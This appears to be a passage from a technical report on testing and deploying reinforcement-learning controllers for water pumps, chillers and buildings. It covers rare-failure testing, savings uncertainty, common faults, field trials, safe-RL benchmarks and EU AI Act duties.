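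Any practical trial is too short to cover rare failures reliably. If a pump fails to start during the morning peak once every five years on average, a one-year trial has only an 18% chance of including such a failure. In a simulator, the designer can create 300 of these failures at different tank levels and demands. If the controller keeps every limit in all 300, the upper bound on its chance of violating a limit in this situation is 1%. With one such pump failure every five years, that bound corresponds to an average of no more than one violation in 500 years from this cause, provided the simulator is accurate and the 300 cases resemble the real ones. The designer has to repeat this test for every other kind of failure, and can't test a kind that nobody has thought of.

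Savings need long tests too. Ali and colleagues plan theirs with a formula from an industry guideline:

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} = \frac{1.26\,t\,\mathrm{CV}}{F}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n'}\Big(1+\frac{2}{n}\Big)\frac{1}{m}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty as a fraction of the saving. CV is the typical error of the baseline's predictions, *F* the saving as a fraction of energy use, *n* the number of baseline days, *m* the number of days under the learned controller, and *t* a factor for the confidence level. With a CV of 8.6% and 68% confidence, measuring a 10% saving to within half its size takes about four weeks, and measuring a 5% saving takes about four months. At 95% confidence, these times rise to about 15 weeks and more than 13 months.

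### Recognising common faults

| Fault | Sign in the measurements | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Switching penalty too small | Frequent switching continues while the reward rises | Add up the reward for a good and a bad day, and correct the penalty |
| Equipment never switches off | Zero switches and running time close to 24 hours a day | Check energy use, and whether the real machine can run at the commanded output |
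| Filter does most of the control | Interventions stay frequent, and the policy keeps making the same blocked proposal | Return to the simulator and train on the filter's corrections |
| Chattering at a limit | Short intervals between switches, all with the level within a few centimetres of one threshold | Make the backup keep control until the level has clearly recovered |
| Wrong counter after a restart | The controller's count differs from the motor's own start counter | Restore the saved value, or assume that the timer has just begun and the budget is used up |
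| Drifting sensor | Two instruments that should agree slowly move apart | Calibrate the sensor, widen the margin and suspend exploration |
| Frozen sensor | The level stays constant while a pump runs or the town draws water | Hand over to a backup that doesn't use that sensor |
| Conflicting limits | The filter rejects every action | Hand over to the backup and find the rules that conflict |

A count of zero switches can look like success, as it did for the simulated heat pump that never stopped.

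Errors in the switch counter are easy to miss because the controller's own record shows it staying within the limit. If a restart at noon resets the daily count, a controller that has already used its eight switches can make eight more. Ali and colleagues save each unit's state in every five-minute cycle so that the software can resume after an abrupt shutdown. The utility should test this recovery by cutting the controller's power in the middle of a simulated pump run.

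Slow drift is harder to find than a frozen reading. Suppose the Worms level sensor drifts by 1 mm a day. After 100 days it reads 10 cm too high, so the water is at 2.9 m when the sensor reads 3 m. A second level sensor or a regular manual measurement would reveal the drift. Comparing the level with the measured flows wouldn't, because an error of 1% in a daily flow of 14,400 cubic metres corresponds to 9 cm of level.

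A learned policy can also come to depend on a sensor error. In one of the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F upper limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce 47°F water, above the limit. The controller should therefore return to an earlier stage after a sensor calibration.

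### Trials on working plants

The trials most relevant to pumps are those Luo and colleagues ran on chillers, which also have large motors that should start rarely. They tested the controller at a university's chiller plant and in a commercial building with shops, homes and a clinic. The controller made a decision every five minutes and explored on the live plant in 5% of them, or about 14 times a day. It first removed the actions that its model predicted would break a limit, then chose randomly among the rest, favouring those that looked promising or uncertain.

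Hand-written rules, not the learned model, set how many chillers ran, and each chiller could turn on and off at most once every two hours. The model could still change the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of this equipment switched, so the trial doesn't show how exploration affected wear.

They found that the model learned relationships from the controller's own varied data that it had failed to learn from about ten times as much data from the old controller. This suggests that live exploration was useful, although they had no time to test the effect of each change separately.

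The trial in a house was more cautious. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let a learned controller set the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. The controller updated itself daily but did not explore deliberately. Some of its learned values became physically impossible, including one implying that sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect the lack of varied data contributed.

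*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a policy that learned offline and then controlled cooling in a working data centre. The operator let the policy control four cooling units in each of two server rooms, then six, and finally all of them.

| Plant | Time under learned control | Energy saving | Limits | Deliberate exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
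| University chiller plant | Alternate days for 3 months | 9% | Kept "most of the time", about as often as under the old controller (shown for one of the two sites) | 5% of decisions |
| Commercial building's chiller plant | Alternate days for 3 months | 13% | As above | 5% of decisions |
| Occupied house | 1 month, with 23 usable days | 20.9% (95% interval 2.6% to 38.3%) | Three complaints of discomfort | None |
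| Data centre, two rooms | More than 2,000 hours | 14% to 21% | No violations reported | None |

The chiller savings are the most convincing because the two controllers alternated under similar conditions. But the trials took place as the weather changed from warm to cool, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

The house's baseline came from an earlier winter, and on a cold day the learned controller kept the rooms one to two degrees below the requested temperature. Part of its saving may therefore come from supplying less heat. The analysis left out days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. That is reasonable for measuring energy use, but a safety report should include those days, because communication failures are among the events the safeguards must handle. The data centre's 21% figure comes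 from comparing one day in November with a few hours in May.

In another trial, described in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), Silvestri and colleagues trained a controller in a simulator and then ran it in a real building for two months of the cooling season. It improved comfort by controlling temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, and it used no more energy.

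Google's data centres are a less certain example. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that critics faulted Google's claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two chiller trials as evidence, but doesn't count the data centres without a public primary source showing that they used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. This is some evidence that the data centres used reinforcement learning, but it doesn't verify the 40% saving.

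A controller that performs well in a trial may not perform well in later years. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned cooling controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed. The measurements should therefore continue after the controller enters full service.

### What the benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for comparing learning methods. According to *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning cover robotics. In Safety Gym, for example, the safety constraints involve hazards in simulated continuous-control tasks. A method can do well on these tasks without having to obey a limit on equipment switching, such as a requirement to keep a motor running for an hour.

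SafeOR-Gym has nine industrial planning problems, and the closest to a pump station is scheduling power generators. Each generator has a minimum time on and a minimum time off. If the policy chooses an action that would break either limit, the environment corrects the action and adds a cost. The simulated generators therefore stay within their limits, and the cost measures how often the policy needed correction.

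The reward combines start-up and shutdown costs with fuel and unmet demand, so a total score doesn't show how many times each generator started or whether one of them did most of the switching. Ramanujam and colleagues also average their results over ten runs of fixed scenarios, which is much weaker evidence than testing on ten different days because demand is the same in each run.

The power-grid environments by Gao and Yu and by Fan and colleagues also include switching in the reward. Anyone using these benchmarks to choose a method for real pumps should record each device's switches separately, both during and after training.

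### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in critical digital infrastructure. A component can qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, so a scheduler that could empty the town's tank needs a legal assessment even if its purpose is to save electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and ensure accuracy and robustness. An operator such as a utility must monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the controller continues to learn, the provider should describe the planned changes in the original assessment, because changes outside that description may require a new assessment.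 These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).
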